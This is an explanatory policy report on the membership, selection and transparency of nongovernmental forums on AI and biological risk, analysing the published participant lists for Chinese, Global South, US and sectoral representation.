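# Who takes part in nongovernmental forums on AI and biological risk: Chinese institutions, the Global South, open science and skeptics

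## What are these forums, and who decides who is invited?

AIxBio is policy specialists' shorthand for the use of artificial intelligence in the life sciences and its risks and benefits. Biologists use AI models to design proteins and to look for new vaccines and drugs. Biosecurity specialists, who try to keep dangerous organisms and the means of making them away from people who would misuse them, worry that the same models could help someone start an outbreak on purpose. In January 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization in Washington, observed that no international body coordinated work on the problem.

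Nongovernmental organizations have since filled part of that gap with forums, meetings at which experts assess the danger and write recommendations for governments, companies and scientists. Nobody elects these experts, and no government has to follow their advice, so a recommendation's influence depends a good deal on who agreed to it. The main forums are NTI's AIxBio Global Forum; NTI's talks with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA); a dialogue among American, Chinese and other experts organized by INHR, a nongovernmental organization with an office in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank; and the Spirit of Asilomar summit, held in California in February 2025.

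### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

Two concerns run through these discussions, and NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (July 2025) gives the fullest public account of both. One is that AI could lower the barriers for people who lack the skill to cause biological harm today. To make a dangerous agent, they would have to learn how to design, build and release it, and work out what went wrong when a step failed. An AI system that supplied the knowledge and helped with the troubleshooting would let them get further, and faster. This would increase the risk even if the agents were no worse than those already known, because more people would be able to use them.

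The other concern is that AI could raise the ceiling, the worst harm anyone could cause. Existing models can design single molecules, such as toxins or proteins that bind to a target in the human body. Later models might design groups of molecules that work together, or the whole genome of a virus, and a skilled attacker could then try to make a pathogen that spreads more easily or kills more often than anything in nature. The signatories conceded that building an organism from an AI design is not trivial and that the timing is uncertain, but they thought this could become feasible within a few years if nobody develops adequate safeguards.

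Concerns about unskilled people mostly involve general-purpose AI models, the broadly trained kind behind chatbots, because these answer questions in ordinary language. Concerns about new biological agents mostly involve biological AI models, which developers train mainly on data such as protein or genome sequences. But AI agents that read the literature, plan experiments and operate laboratory robots could help either an amateur or an expert, and a former US official who took part in talks with Chinese experts in 2024 was troubled by the use of both kinds of model together. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which came out of the INHR/CNAS dialogue, covers both kinds of model and both concerns.

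Judging the two concerns takes different kinds of expertise. Whether an amateur could succeed with a chatbot's help depends largely on the laboratory work and how much of it a person can learn from text, while virologists and people who build the relevant models are needed to judge whether a model could design a worse virus. Some researchers think the forums overstate either danger, which is one reason to ask who took part.

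### NTI's AIxBio Global Forum

The forum began as a recommendation in a 2023 NTI report. On 11 January 2024 NTI gathered experts in synthetic biology, machine learning, bioinformatics and security policy to sketch what the forum might look like, and said it would keep working with experts to settle the structure and "identify key participants". The forum held its first meeting online on 10 and 11 April. NTI reported that more than 25 people attended, including staff of the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind, experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, and representatives of multilateral institutions. They discussed scope, structure and first priorities. They also wanted countries without advanced AI to take part, because "the risks will come for free", as one participant put it, while those countries would need to invest before they saw any benefit.

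In early June NTI brought more than 25 experts to Cambridge, England, for its annual meeting on biosecurity innovation. Participants commented on two NTI papers, a discussion paper on a research agenda and a white paper on how the forum should work. The published white paper, *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024), compares seven existing organizations and recommends that the forum start out like the World Economic Forum or the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss-based foundation. Both are independent and deal with industry and governments. For the longer term, NTI staff considered a place inside a UN agency, modeled on the body that sets rules for civil aviation. They noted that aviation standards take two years or more to write, which is too slow for AI, and they doubted that countries would agree on a new UN body.

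Two working groups followed in the autumn, with more than 50 experts across the two sessions, according to Nikki Teran, writing for NTI. On 25 September one group discussed safeguards for biodesign tools, software that proposes new proteins and other biological parts. It considered managed access, which means giving a tool only to vetted users, and a standard for recording how a customer had used a design tool, so that a company asked to make the DNA could better judge the customer's intentions. On 17 October the other group discussed horizon scanning (the early detection of technical advances that change the risk), risk assessment, and capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do. The groups pass their work to the full forum for discussion. The forum's main public outputs since then have been the July 2025 statement and periodic horizon scans.

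NTI meant the forum to become an independent entity with its own staff within two to three years, a period that runs to the middle of 2027. For now, NTI is still the convener, and it mentions no separate entity on the forum's page, *AIxBio Global Forum*, which has entries from 2026.

### The other three forums

The INHR/CNAS trilateral dialogue grew out of talks about military AI. Its three sides are the United States, China and a group of other countries that includes India, Russia, Poland and Norway. The participants are retired generals, diplomats, technical experts and business people. In May 2024 the dialogue set up an AIxBio working group, which met in Thailand, in the United States and online. During 2025 the group consulted experts alongside larger meetings, including the World AI Conference in Shanghai and a Geneva meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that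 bans such weapons. In December 2025 this work led to twenty recommendations, which INHR presented at an event with Chinese, American and Indian experts, according to its *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity* (2025). Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate part of their proceeds, paid for the dialogue.

This is a Track II dialogue, a meeting of nongovernmental experts from countries whose official contacts are limited. In Track I, the official channel, diplomats speak for their governments. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) gives a rare inside account. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general, said the purpose was to have candid discussions that the two governments might not be able to have. Another participant said that former officials pass on the results to their old colleagues and hope the Chinese side does the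 same. The article names neither INHR nor CNAS, but it very probably describes the same dialogue, because the country, the month and the plan to move on to chemical and biological threats all match. If so, the dialogue's work on AI goes back to about 2018. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) also fits, since American, Indian, European and Chinese experts spent nearly two years on the subject that Shanahan's group hoped to finish in Thailand.

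NTI and CACDA run a second Track II channel, on biosecurity in general. After an exchange in 2024, they met online on 14 and 15 January 2025, with Jaime Yassif of NTI and Dai Huaicheng, CACDA's secretary general, as co-chairs. The four topics were AI, oversight of research that could be used for harm, screening of DNA orders and training of younger specialists. The two organizations met again in Beijing in November 2025, with experts from universities, industry and nongovernmental organizations, and afterwards issued the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*. Neither the statement nor NTI's report of the Beijing meeting lists the participants or names a funder.

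The Spirit of Asilomar summit was a large, mostly academic event held once, from 23 to 26 February 2025. It marked the anniversary of a 1975 meeting at the Asilomar conference grounds, where molecular biologists met to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different species. The organizers were Rice University, Stanford University and the Science History Institute, a museum and library in Philadelphia, which also counted the summit as its *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*. More than 300 people came, according to *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025), an article in Rice's magazine. The organizers reserved places for 60 "next-generation leaders". AI and biotechnology was one of five themes. The summit resulted in a set of short statements that the organizers called entreaties. Several institutes and schools at Rice contributed money, and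 one of them paid for six graduate students and four scholars from the southern United States to attend.

### Convener, member, signatory, attendee

People take part in these forums at four levels, which press releases tend not to distinguish. A convener sets the agenda. A member holds a standing seat and can return to an argument at the next meeting. A signatory endorses a text, and an attendee is present at a meeting. NTI was the convener at Cambridge in 2024, and it wrote the papers that the experts commented on.

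The July 2025 statement shows why the difference matters. NTI explained in *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* that outside experts had joined the forum in issuing the statement, and invited others to sign. An email address for new signatories appears below the text. A scientist who signed a month later would have endorsed the statement without working on it, but would be listed in the same way as a member who had argued over the draft.

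The list of endorsers on INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* is not a reliable guide to who helped write the text. CNAS experts helped write it, but CNAS is not listed because its policy is not to make institutional endorsements. A later copy adds Pour Demain and AI Safety Asia and drops St. Petersburg State University, but its twenty points are unchanged except for one comma. The two new organizations may have contributed to earlier discussions, but they endorsed wording that was already finished.

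Signatures on these texts also differ in whether they commit an institution. NTI's signatories signed as individuals, and NTI notes that their affiliations do not imply institutional endorsement. Members of INHR's working group spoke as individuals, and organizations then endorsed the result. Only the two co-chairs signed the NTI–CACDA statement. So a Chinese university's name beside a text may mean that the university supports it, or only that someone who works there does.

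### How people get a seat

Participants mostly join because the convener invites them. NTI published one rule, in the white paper, which was that membership of a working group should depend on interest and on the "ability to substantively contribute to development of risk-reduction solutions". It added that the forum should include views from the global north and south. These criteria don't specify who applies them, and NTI described no nomination procedure, selection committee or fixed number of seats for any region or field. The white paper also came after the April meeting, so the first participants were chosen before anyone had published a rule for choosing them. The rule also tilts against researchers who doubt that the risk is large, because they have less obvious reason to be in a group that exists to reduce it, although nothing in the rule excludes them.

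INHR published no selection rule in its recommendations, which state only that the dialogue is open to participants from more countries. Track II practice favors people with government connections. DefenseScoop described the participants in these talks as influential experts with close ties to their governments, and without such ties a participant cannot relay the discussion to officials at home. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), on the think tank's long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds that such meetings can take up issues before governments have fully formed their positions. That is a sound reason to invite retired generals and diplomats, but a weaker one to invite a microbiologist from a country with no part in the rivalry or a critic of the whole enterprise.

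The organizers of the Asilomar summit approved registrations. Tina Stevens and Stuart Newman, two longstanding critics of the biotechnology industry, reported before the summit that the organizers had invited some civil society critics and refused at least one, a practicing scientist (*Asilomar déjà vu?*, 2025). They did not name the scientist or give a reason for the refusal, so it is hard to know what to make of it. During the summit, other groups went further and disputed the democratic legitimacy of anything it might conclude, according to the advocacy site GMWatch (*Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*, 2025). Unlike the other forums, the summit had a public threshold for its texts. Cernea Clark put it at 30 participants willing to be authors or endorsers of an entreaty. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant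 DNA guidelines* gives it as 10 percent of attendees, which is about the same number.

Confidentiality rules limit what outsiders can learn about these meetings. Many closed meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it. NTI does not state on the forum's page or in its meeting reports whether it applied the rule, and neither does INHR in its recommendations, but both write as if they did. NTI quotes "one participant" and "one discussant", and INHR notes that its text does not necessarily reflect the views of every participant, without recording who disagreed or about what. According to Stevens and Newman, participants at Asilomar could declare any working discussion off the record, and the organizers encouraged journalists to hold their reports until the summit was over. Such rules let a Chinese or American expert depart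 from the official line at little risk, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whether a dissenter spoke up and lost the argument or never attended.

Funders take part in different ways. Founders Pledge paid for the INHR/CNAS dialogue but is not among the endorsers of its recommendations. Sentinel Bio, which CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* describes as a new philanthropic fund, endorsed those recommendations. Its representative, Claire Qureshi, also sits in NTI's forum and signed the 2025 statement. NTI does not say whether Sentinel Bio gives money to the forum. Having a seat does not prove that a funder has influence, and a fund that specializes in biosecurity has expertise to offer, but other members may hope for its grants. The Asilomar organizers faced the same suspicion of funder influence because Amgen, a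 drug company, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, were among the summit's supporters. The organizers said that funders had no direct influence on its design or aims.

NTI's staff anticipated this difficulty in the white paper. They recommended that the forum be open about its finances, as IBBIS is, and that whoever ran it protect it from undue influence by any one organization or government. Neither the white paper nor the forum's page names any of the forum's funders.

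## What do the published lists of names show?

Three public lists name people or organizations that have backed the forums or their texts. NTI publishes a roster of its forum's members, the web page of NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* lists 43 signatories, and INHR lists the 15 organizations that endorsed its recommendations. About one in ten people on each of NTI's lists works at a Chinese institution, and more than a quarter of INHR's endorsers are Chinese. Lower-income countries (those the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income, not counting China) are best represented on the roster, with seven of the 19 names. Their share of the signatories is less than half as large, and almost half of the signatories work in the United States.

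The roster in the table below is from the end of August 2026, and INHR's list is from the end of May. Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| | NTI forum members | Signatories of NTI's statement | INHR/CNAS endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 19 people | 43 people | 15 organizations |
| **Country of institution** | | | |
| Mainland China | 2 (11%) | 4 (9%) | 4 (27%) |
| Hong Kong | 0 | 0 | 1 (7%) |
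| Lower-income countries | 7 (37%) | 7 (16%) | 2 (13%) |
| United States | 3 (16%) | 20 (47%) | 3 (20%) |
| Other high-income countries | 5 (26%) | 10 (23%) | 5 (33%) |
| Unclear | 2 (11%) | 2 (5%) | 0 |
| **Sector** | | | |
| Developers of general-purpose AI models | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DNA suppliers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Universities and research institutes | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Advocacy groups, think tanks and other nonprofits | 6 | 16 | 9 |
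| Funders | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Government agencies | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Other firms and consultancies | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| No current affiliation given | 2 | 2 | 0 |

### How the countries were assigned

Each person is counted under the country of the institution listed beside their name, and each organization under the country of its main office. INHR gives countries for its endorsers, and where it gives two, the first is used. NTI rarely gives countries, which makes a small consultancy harder to place than a well-known institution such as Stanford University. The income classes are the World Bank's for 2025.

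Where someone works matters because it usually determines which government they can advise and whose rules apply to their research. Nationality might matter too, but none of the lists records it. A Nigerian virologist who had moved to Boston would count as American, and the affiliations don't show how many of the 20 US-based signatories come from lower-income countries. If four do, counting them by country of origin would raise the lower-income share of the signatories from 16% to 26%, still well below the roster's 37%.

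Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, is the hardest Chinese case to classify. INHR lists it as "China, Singapore", and its chief representative in these forums, Brian Tse, is on both of NTI's lists. It counts as Chinese in the table. Counting it as Singaporean would lower the Chinese share from 11% to 5% on the roster, from 9% to 7% among the signatories and from 27% to 20% among INHR's endorsers. AI Safety Asia, which INHR places in Hong Kong, has its own row because the World Bank classes Hong Kong separately. Counting it with the mainland would bring the Chinese endorsers to five out of 15, or 33%. INHR's Chinese share is therefore between 20% and 33%, and even the lower figure is about twice the share on either of NTI's lists.

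International bodies count under their host countries. The table lists the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which finances vaccine research, as Norwegian and IBBIS as Swiss. This is a little misleading, since neither represents its host country. Leaving such bodies out would raise the lower-income share only slightly, from 37% to 41% on the roster and from 16% to 17% among the signatories.

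The lower-income count depends more on how a few small organizations are classified. The Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium works across Africa from Lagos, so its representative, Ayodotun Bobadoye, counts as Nigerian. Zakariyau Yusuf's Tech Governance Project also appears to be Nigerian. Without these two, there would be five lower-income members on the roster (26%) and five lower-income signatories (12%). 4NBIO, the affiliation of the signatory Santanu Dasgupta, is in the "unclear" row. If it is in a lower-income country, the signatories' total rises to eight (19%). The roster has the larger share either way.

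INHR's list is so short that each organization accounts for about seven percentage points. Only two endorsers are lower-income, the United Services Institution of India and the Centre du Commerce International pour le Développement, which INHR places in "Guinea, Switzerland". Counting the Centre as Swiss would cut the lower-income share from 13% to 7%. INHR's own country is also ambiguous. The cover of its December 2025 version puts the United States first, but the list inside puts Switzerland first. Counting INHR as American would give the United States four endorsers, as many as mainland China.

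That December version had 14 endorsers, including St. Petersburg State University. The university's departure didn't change the number of endorsers from lower-income countries, but only because the World Bank had moved Russia into the high-income class in 2024. Under the earlier classification, three of the 14 endorsers (21%) would have been from lower-income countries.

### The same few institutions

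The three lists have ten Chinese entries, but these come from only five institutions. Concordia AI and the Tianjin University Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy are each on all three lists, making up six of the ten. The Chinese Academy of Sciences accounts for two more, through the AI researcher Yi Zeng, who signed NTI's statement, and a photosynthesis research laboratory that endorsed INHR's recommendations. The other two are Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who signed NTI's statement, and the Horizon Insights Center, which endorsed INHR's recommendations. The lists don't show what these institutions did in the meetings.

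Lower-income countries have 16 entries, seven of them Nigerian and five Indian. The others are two entries for Maria Espona of the Argentine consultancy ArgIQ, one for Lobna Ben Khelifa of Applied Science University in Jordan, and the Guinean center. Nobody is listed from a Brazilian, Indonesian, South African or Pakistani institution, for instance. In its white paper, NTI said the forum would have to balance regional representation against the need to stay "action-oriented and agile", but it set no numerical targets. Seven of 19 is a substantial share for a forum of this kind, though the seven come from only four countries.

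Thirteen of the 19 members on NTI's roster also signed the statement, but the other 30 signatories are not on the roster. Of those 30, 18 work in the United States, and only two clearly work at institutions in lower-income countries: Judith Chukwuebinim Okolo of Nigeria's National Biotechnology Research and Development Agency and Lakshmy Ramakrishnan of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. A likely reason for the large American share is that NTI wanted well-known names, such as the Harvard geneticist George Church, and many of the best-known people in this field work at American universities and policy groups. But some of the 30 may be forum members who preferred to stay off the roster. If Americans were more likely to make that choice, the forum itself would be more American than the roster suggests.

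Six members on the roster didn't sign the statement. Two of them, Ben Khelifa and Ravi Panwar, a retired Indian general, are from lower-income countries. The missing signatures don't show that the six disagreed with the statement, because the roster is a year newer and some of them may have joined later, while others may work for employers that discourage signing public statements.

### Who is missing by sector

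Very few people on the lists come from the companies that would have to apply many of the safeguards. Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, who is on NTI's roster, and Anjali Gopal of Anthropic, who signed the statement, are the only people from companies that develop leading general-purpose AI models. No Chinese developer appears on any of the lists. The only representative of a DNA supplier is James Diggans of the American company Twist Bioscience, who is on the roster and also signed the statement. INHR's endorsers include neither kind of company, although INHR recommends that governments involve AI and biotechnology companies in planning new rules. Two smaller firms did endorse its text, Ailurus Ltd in the United Kingdom and Alethia XAI in Poland. The table groups both with other firms, but Alethia XAI could arguably count as an AI company.

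People from universities, research institutes and nonprofits make up 31 of the 43 signatories and 12 of INHR's 15 endorsers. Academic and advocacy work are hard to separate, since the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Tianjin center count as university bodies but both work on policy. Nicole Wheeler's employer, the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency, could go in either of two rows because it is a government body that funds research.

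The lists name few government employees. NTI describes the forum as including "a diverse international group of policy makers", but Wheeler is the only person on the roster who works for a government agency. Okolo is the only other government employee among the signatories. Steph Guerra signed as a former White House official, and no serving US or Chinese official is on any of the lists. Serving officials may well have taken part and asked NTI not to name them, because their employers might object to an apparent endorsement. Or NTI may be using "policy makers" loosely, to include former officials and advisers.

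The listed affiliations also omit some ties to the convener, NTI. Two signatories, Jaime Yassif and Hayley Severance, signed with an NTI affiliation. A third, Nikki Teran, signed under the name of a company called Emerging Technology Solutions, but in late 2024 she wrote about the forum's working groups as an NTI consultant. None of this is improper, and three of 43 names is a small share, but a count by affiliation slightly understates the number of NTI's own people.

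### What the lists leave out

NTI says that its forum has "more than 25" members but names only those "who wished to highlight their participation". Beth Cameron of Brown University is not on the roster, but her biography in the National Academies' *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence* describes her as a current member.

The missing names could change the results. The smallest forum that fits NTI's description has 26 members, and six of them are unknown once the 19 on the roster and Cameron are counted. The Chinese share of that forum would be 8% if none of the six works at a Chinese institution and 31% if all of them do. The share from lower-income countries would be between 27% and 50%. The extremes are unlikely, but the true shares could differ from the roster's by several points in either direction. A larger forum would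 have more unknown members and a wider range.

A member may also miss meetings, and NTI can invite people who are not members. NTI named Anthropic among the companies at the forum's first meeting in April 2024, but nobody from Anthropic is on the roster. It gave some participants' countries but not how many people came from each, and it published no list of names for the two working-group sessions that autumn. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) says that the evaluation working group NTI and Concordia AI set up in 2026 keeps its membership list private.

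Another weakness of the list of signatories is that it keeps changing. The July 2025 PDF of the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* (2025) has 40 names. The web page has the same 40 plus Yi Zeng, Santanu Dasgupta and Sigrid Bratlie of the Norwegian think tank Langsikt. With Zeng, signatories at Chinese institutions went from three of 40 (7.5%) to four of 43 (9.3%). The PDF is the better record of who had signed when NTI released the statement, though it may be incomplete, because its heading is "Signatories include".

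The signatories agreed to less than NTI's announcement might suggest. The statement they signed describes the risks and calls in general terms for governance and technical safeguards. The more specific recommendations in the accompanying news release, such as having research funders consider biosecurity when they award grants, are NTI's own. The signatures of Yao and Tomori, for example, are not evidence of what they think about conditions on grants.

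INHR's list has the opposite problem, because it shows which organizations supported detailed recommendations but not which people discussed them. INHR names 13 countries whose experts take part in the wider dialogue. Six of them (Denmark, France, Ireland, Korea, Norway and Sweden) have no organization among the endorsers, and Russia has had none since St. Petersburg State University dropped off the list. Guinea and Belgium have endorsers but are not among the 13. An expert from Seoul may have influenced the text without the list showing it, and an endorser may have had no part in the dialogue until INHR consulted it.

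None of the three lists records who drafted the text, who spoke in the meetings or whose objections led to a change. The cover of INHR's December 2025 version credits only "INHR experts" with developing the recommendations, although CNAS experts helped. Adding CNAS to the endorsers would give the United States and mainland China four organizations each out of 16, but the count would still not distinguish a co-host that helped with the writing from an organization that only approved the result.

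Published lists can disclose more, as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, do for their committee on biological threats from AI. They give a biography for each of the 15 members, including some financial interests, such as the chair's stock in a biotechnology company. The biographies can also correct an outdated affiliation. For example, Guerra signed NTI's statement as a former White House official but now leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organization RAND. Two of the 15 members work in lower-income countries, one at a South African university and one at an Indian drug discovery company, and none works at a Chinese institution.

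## How have Chinese institutions taken part?

Chinese experts attended the first meeting of NTI's forum in April 2024, and Chinese organizations have since taken on organizing roles. CACDA runs a biosecurity dialogue jointly with NTI, and in August 2026 Concordia AI and NTI launched a working group within the forum. The same few institutions account for most of this activity. Serving officials and the companies that build China's AI models and make its synthetic DNA are almost absent from the public record of participation.

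### From guests to hosts

Chinese experts gained three places to discuss AIxBio or related subjects within about two months in 2024. CACDA and NTI held their first biosecurity dialogue on 2 April, NTI's forum met the following week, and in May the INHR/CNAS dialogue, which already had Chinese participants, set up its AIxBio working group. By then AI safety had become a respectable subject in Chinese policy circles. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) traced the interest to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s and argued that invitations abroad, such as to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, had made the subject legitimate, though it ranked below economic growth.

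The Tianjin University Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy, which Zhang Weiwen represents in NTI's forum, is the only regular Chinese participant that specializes in biological safety. It probably influenced an INHR text that advised governments to involve companies in discussing codes of conduct. A footnote recommended the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists as a precedent. The guidelines bear the name of the center's home city, and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, has endorsed them. INHR's other footnotes cite only the World Health Organization and the EU's AI Act. INHR doesn't record who proposed the reference to the guidelines, but its inclusion suggests that Chinese participants contributed ideas and didn't only sign.

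Concordia AI has the widest role. It is on all three public lists and now convenes a working group with NTI. It specializes in the safety of advanced AI, not biology. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, it ran a forum on AI safety and governance. It also co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua University centers, according to its *Special Edition* on the conference. Its regular work with both Chinese laboratories and Western think tanks makes it a natural partner for NTI. But Concordia AI also writes a good deal of the English-language reporting on AI safety in China, including accounts of events it took part in, so its judgments of those events' importance deserve some caution.

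### The dialogue between NTI and CACDA

CACDA, an arms control association, also works with NTI on nuclear security. On 28 and 29 July 2026, the two organizations and China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center hosted a nuclear security dialogue, part of a series that began in 2018. NTI said that strategic competition had derailed official engagement on nuclear security and that it was trying to keep experts talking. CACDA's experience with such meetings may be why NTI chose it, rather than a biological institute, as its biosecurity partner.

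More than 20 American and Chinese experts from universities, industry and nongovernmental organizations joined the online meeting of 2 April 2024, according to NTI. They discussed definitions of key terms, possible joint work, and ways to govern dual-use research, which is legitimate research that could also be used to cause harm. NTI didn't mention AI in its account of the meeting. AI was one of four topics in January 2025, and it was in the title of the joint statement from the Beijing meeting that November. So this group added AI to its earlier work on laboratories and DNA, whereas the INHR/CNAS dialogue started with military AI and later took up biology.

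The participants in the January 2025 meeting gathered in person in Beijing in the second half of the year, as they had hoped. The resulting text, NTI and CACDA's *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026* (2026), came out in February, about three months after the Beijing meeting. By the time NTI announced it, Jaime Yassif, the American co-chair, was no longer NTI's vice president for biological policy. NTI and CACDA said they would continue the dialogue.

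NTI gave an attendance figure only for the first of these meetings. That figure covers both countries, so if the two sides were roughly equal in size, about ten Chinese experts took part.

| Date | Meeting | Place | Published attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2024 | NTI–CACDA dialogue | Online | More than 20 US and Chinese experts |
| 14–15 January 2025 | NTI–CACDA dialogue | Online | No figure |
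| July 2025 | INHR/CNAS AIxBio working group | Shanghai | No figure |
| November 2025 | NTI–CACDA dialogue | Beijing | No figure |
| August 2026 (launch) | NTI–Concordia AI evaluation working group | Not announced | Private membership |

NTI described the participants by sector without naming them, and the sectors for Beijing were the same three as in 2024. Someone from Chinese industry therefore probably attended, but they could have worked for an AI developer, a DNA maker, a drug company or a consultancy.

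### The 2025 meeting in Shanghai

The AIxBio working group that met experts in Shanghai in 2025 belonged to the INHR/CNAS dialogue, not to NTI's AIxBio Global Forum, which has its own working groups. INHR said its group met specialists at the World AI Conference, held from 26 to 28 July, but it didn't publish an agenda or attendees' names.

The conference is China's flagship AI event. Premier Li Qiang opened it in 2025, for the second year in a row, and ministers met delegations from more than 30 countries and international organizations. A working group that met there could easily have talked to Chinese scientists and officials who would not have traveled to Geneva or Washington, though INHR doesn't report that any officials attended the group's meeting. The location may help explain why the Chinese endorsers include the photosynthesis laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which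 has no other visible role in the AIxBio forums and is not the kind of institution that arms control specialists usually invite.

### The working group on evaluations

Concordia AI, a Chinese organization, became a co-convener within NTI's forum in August 2026, when it and NTI launched the AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice. SecureBio, an American biosecurity nonprofit, provided technical input. NTI said the group's members would be evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose organizations test what AI systems can do in biology.

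The group is meant to solve the problem of two teams testing the same model and getting different results. One team might set the model's reasoning effort to "high" and the other to "max", or they might give it different tools, and evaluators do not always report such settings. AI developers use these evaluations to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards or restricted access, and a government could mistake a difference in testing for a difference between models. This is more likely when the evaluators work in countries that have little technical contact with each other, as many of these do.

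Participation is by invitation. Evaluators who want to join contact NTI, which arranges a call to decide whether their work fits. NTI doesn't explain how much say Concordia AI has in the choice, although Concordia AI presumably knows the Chinese evaluators better. Discussions follow the Chatham House Rule, which protects only the speaker's identity, so members are still bound by any confidentiality they owe their employers.

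The limits on information are much stricter than in an ordinary closed meeting. Members may discuss only lawfully public information, and they must keep the analysis general. They may not share exact prompts, ways to get around a model's safeguards, unpublished test questions, model weights, source code or biological protocols. NTI gives no reason for this, but some of its wording, such as "technical data or technology", resembles US export-control rules, which mostly exempt published information. If the members include both Chinese laboratories and American companies, they have an obvious reason to stay well within those rules.

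The group can still do useful work within these limits. It can compare two published evaluations of one model, work out which settings differed, and agree on what future reports should disclose. It can also design a study in general terms for each organization to carry out at home and publish, so that the group could compare the results. NTI plans an exercise in which every member uses the same finding, real or hypothetical, to decide whether a model should be released and with what safeguards. If the Chinese and American members reached different decisions, the exercise could show whether they disagreed about the evidence, the likely attacker or the amount of risk they would accept.

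But the rules prevent some of the most valuable exchanges. Evaluators often keep biology questions private, partly because a model trained on them would get misleadingly high scores. Under the group's rules, a Chinese and an American laboratory can't show each other their private questions to check whether their tests are equally hard. Members also can't warn each other of an unpublished weakness in a model's biological safeguards. The group will not certify evaluations, audit companies or decide whether a model should be released. The rules also favor organizations that already publish their methods, because the group has little to examine from those that don't.

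By early October 2026, NTI had apparently issued only the launch notice and an overview of the group's plans. The group plans to produce a research agenda, a classification of evaluations, a template for reporting results and the decision exercise. Two months is a short time for this work, so the lack of output isn't evidence of failure. The private membership list is a bigger obstacle to judging the group. It may let a Chinese company or state institute take part without attracting criticism at home or in Washington, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the Chinese side extends beyond Concordia AI and its usual partners.

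### Who is missing

About 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. This is a share of companies, not of DNA sold, but it is large enough that their absence from the named participants matters. Synthesis screening, in which DNA makers check orders and customers, works poorly if a refused customer can turn to a less careful supplier. NTI and CACDA discussed screening in January 2025 and later recommended making it mandatory, but the Chinese companies that would have to do it may or may not have attended the meeting.

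China's developers of general-purpose AI models are also missing from the published names, although some sign documents on AI safety. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the developer StepFun, signed the Shanghai Consensus of July 2025, a statement by Chinese and foreign scientists on keeping advanced AI under human control. By then, 22 Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments. A revised commitment calls for assessing the abuse of AI in high-risk settings but doesn't define the risks. The developers may not have been invited to the AIxBio forums, or may have left the subject to specialists. They could also be in NTI's new evaluation group, since some developers test their own models for biological risk.

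NTI mentioned no officials in its accounts of the meetings with CACDA, and no serving Chinese official is on the public lists. Their absence is normal for an unofficial dialogue. CACDA may brief officials afterwards, but neither it nor NTI has described any such briefing. Former officials are easier to find in AI safety generally. For example, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, signed the Shanghai Consensus.

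The same few people take part repeatedly. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award in computer science, and Brian Tse both signed NTI's statement and the Shanghai Consensus. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed NTI's statement and co-led a report for a Chinese state-organized conference. All three work in AI, so Zhang's center in Tianjin represents biological safety almost by itself. A small group can get to know its foreign counterparts well, but this one will be weaker on laboratory practice than on AI policy, and foreign participants could easily mistake its views for those of Chinese scientists as a whole.

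### Forums that China convenes

Officials, companies and experts from lower-income countries are easier to find in the forums that China organizes itself. In November 2025 the World Internet Conference, which China's main AI regulator organizes, released *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report by Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Around 40 experts contributed, including employees of Lenovo and Nokia Shanghai Bell, a scholar from the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, and Edson Prestes of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil. No Brazilian institution is on any of the nongovernmental forums' lists.

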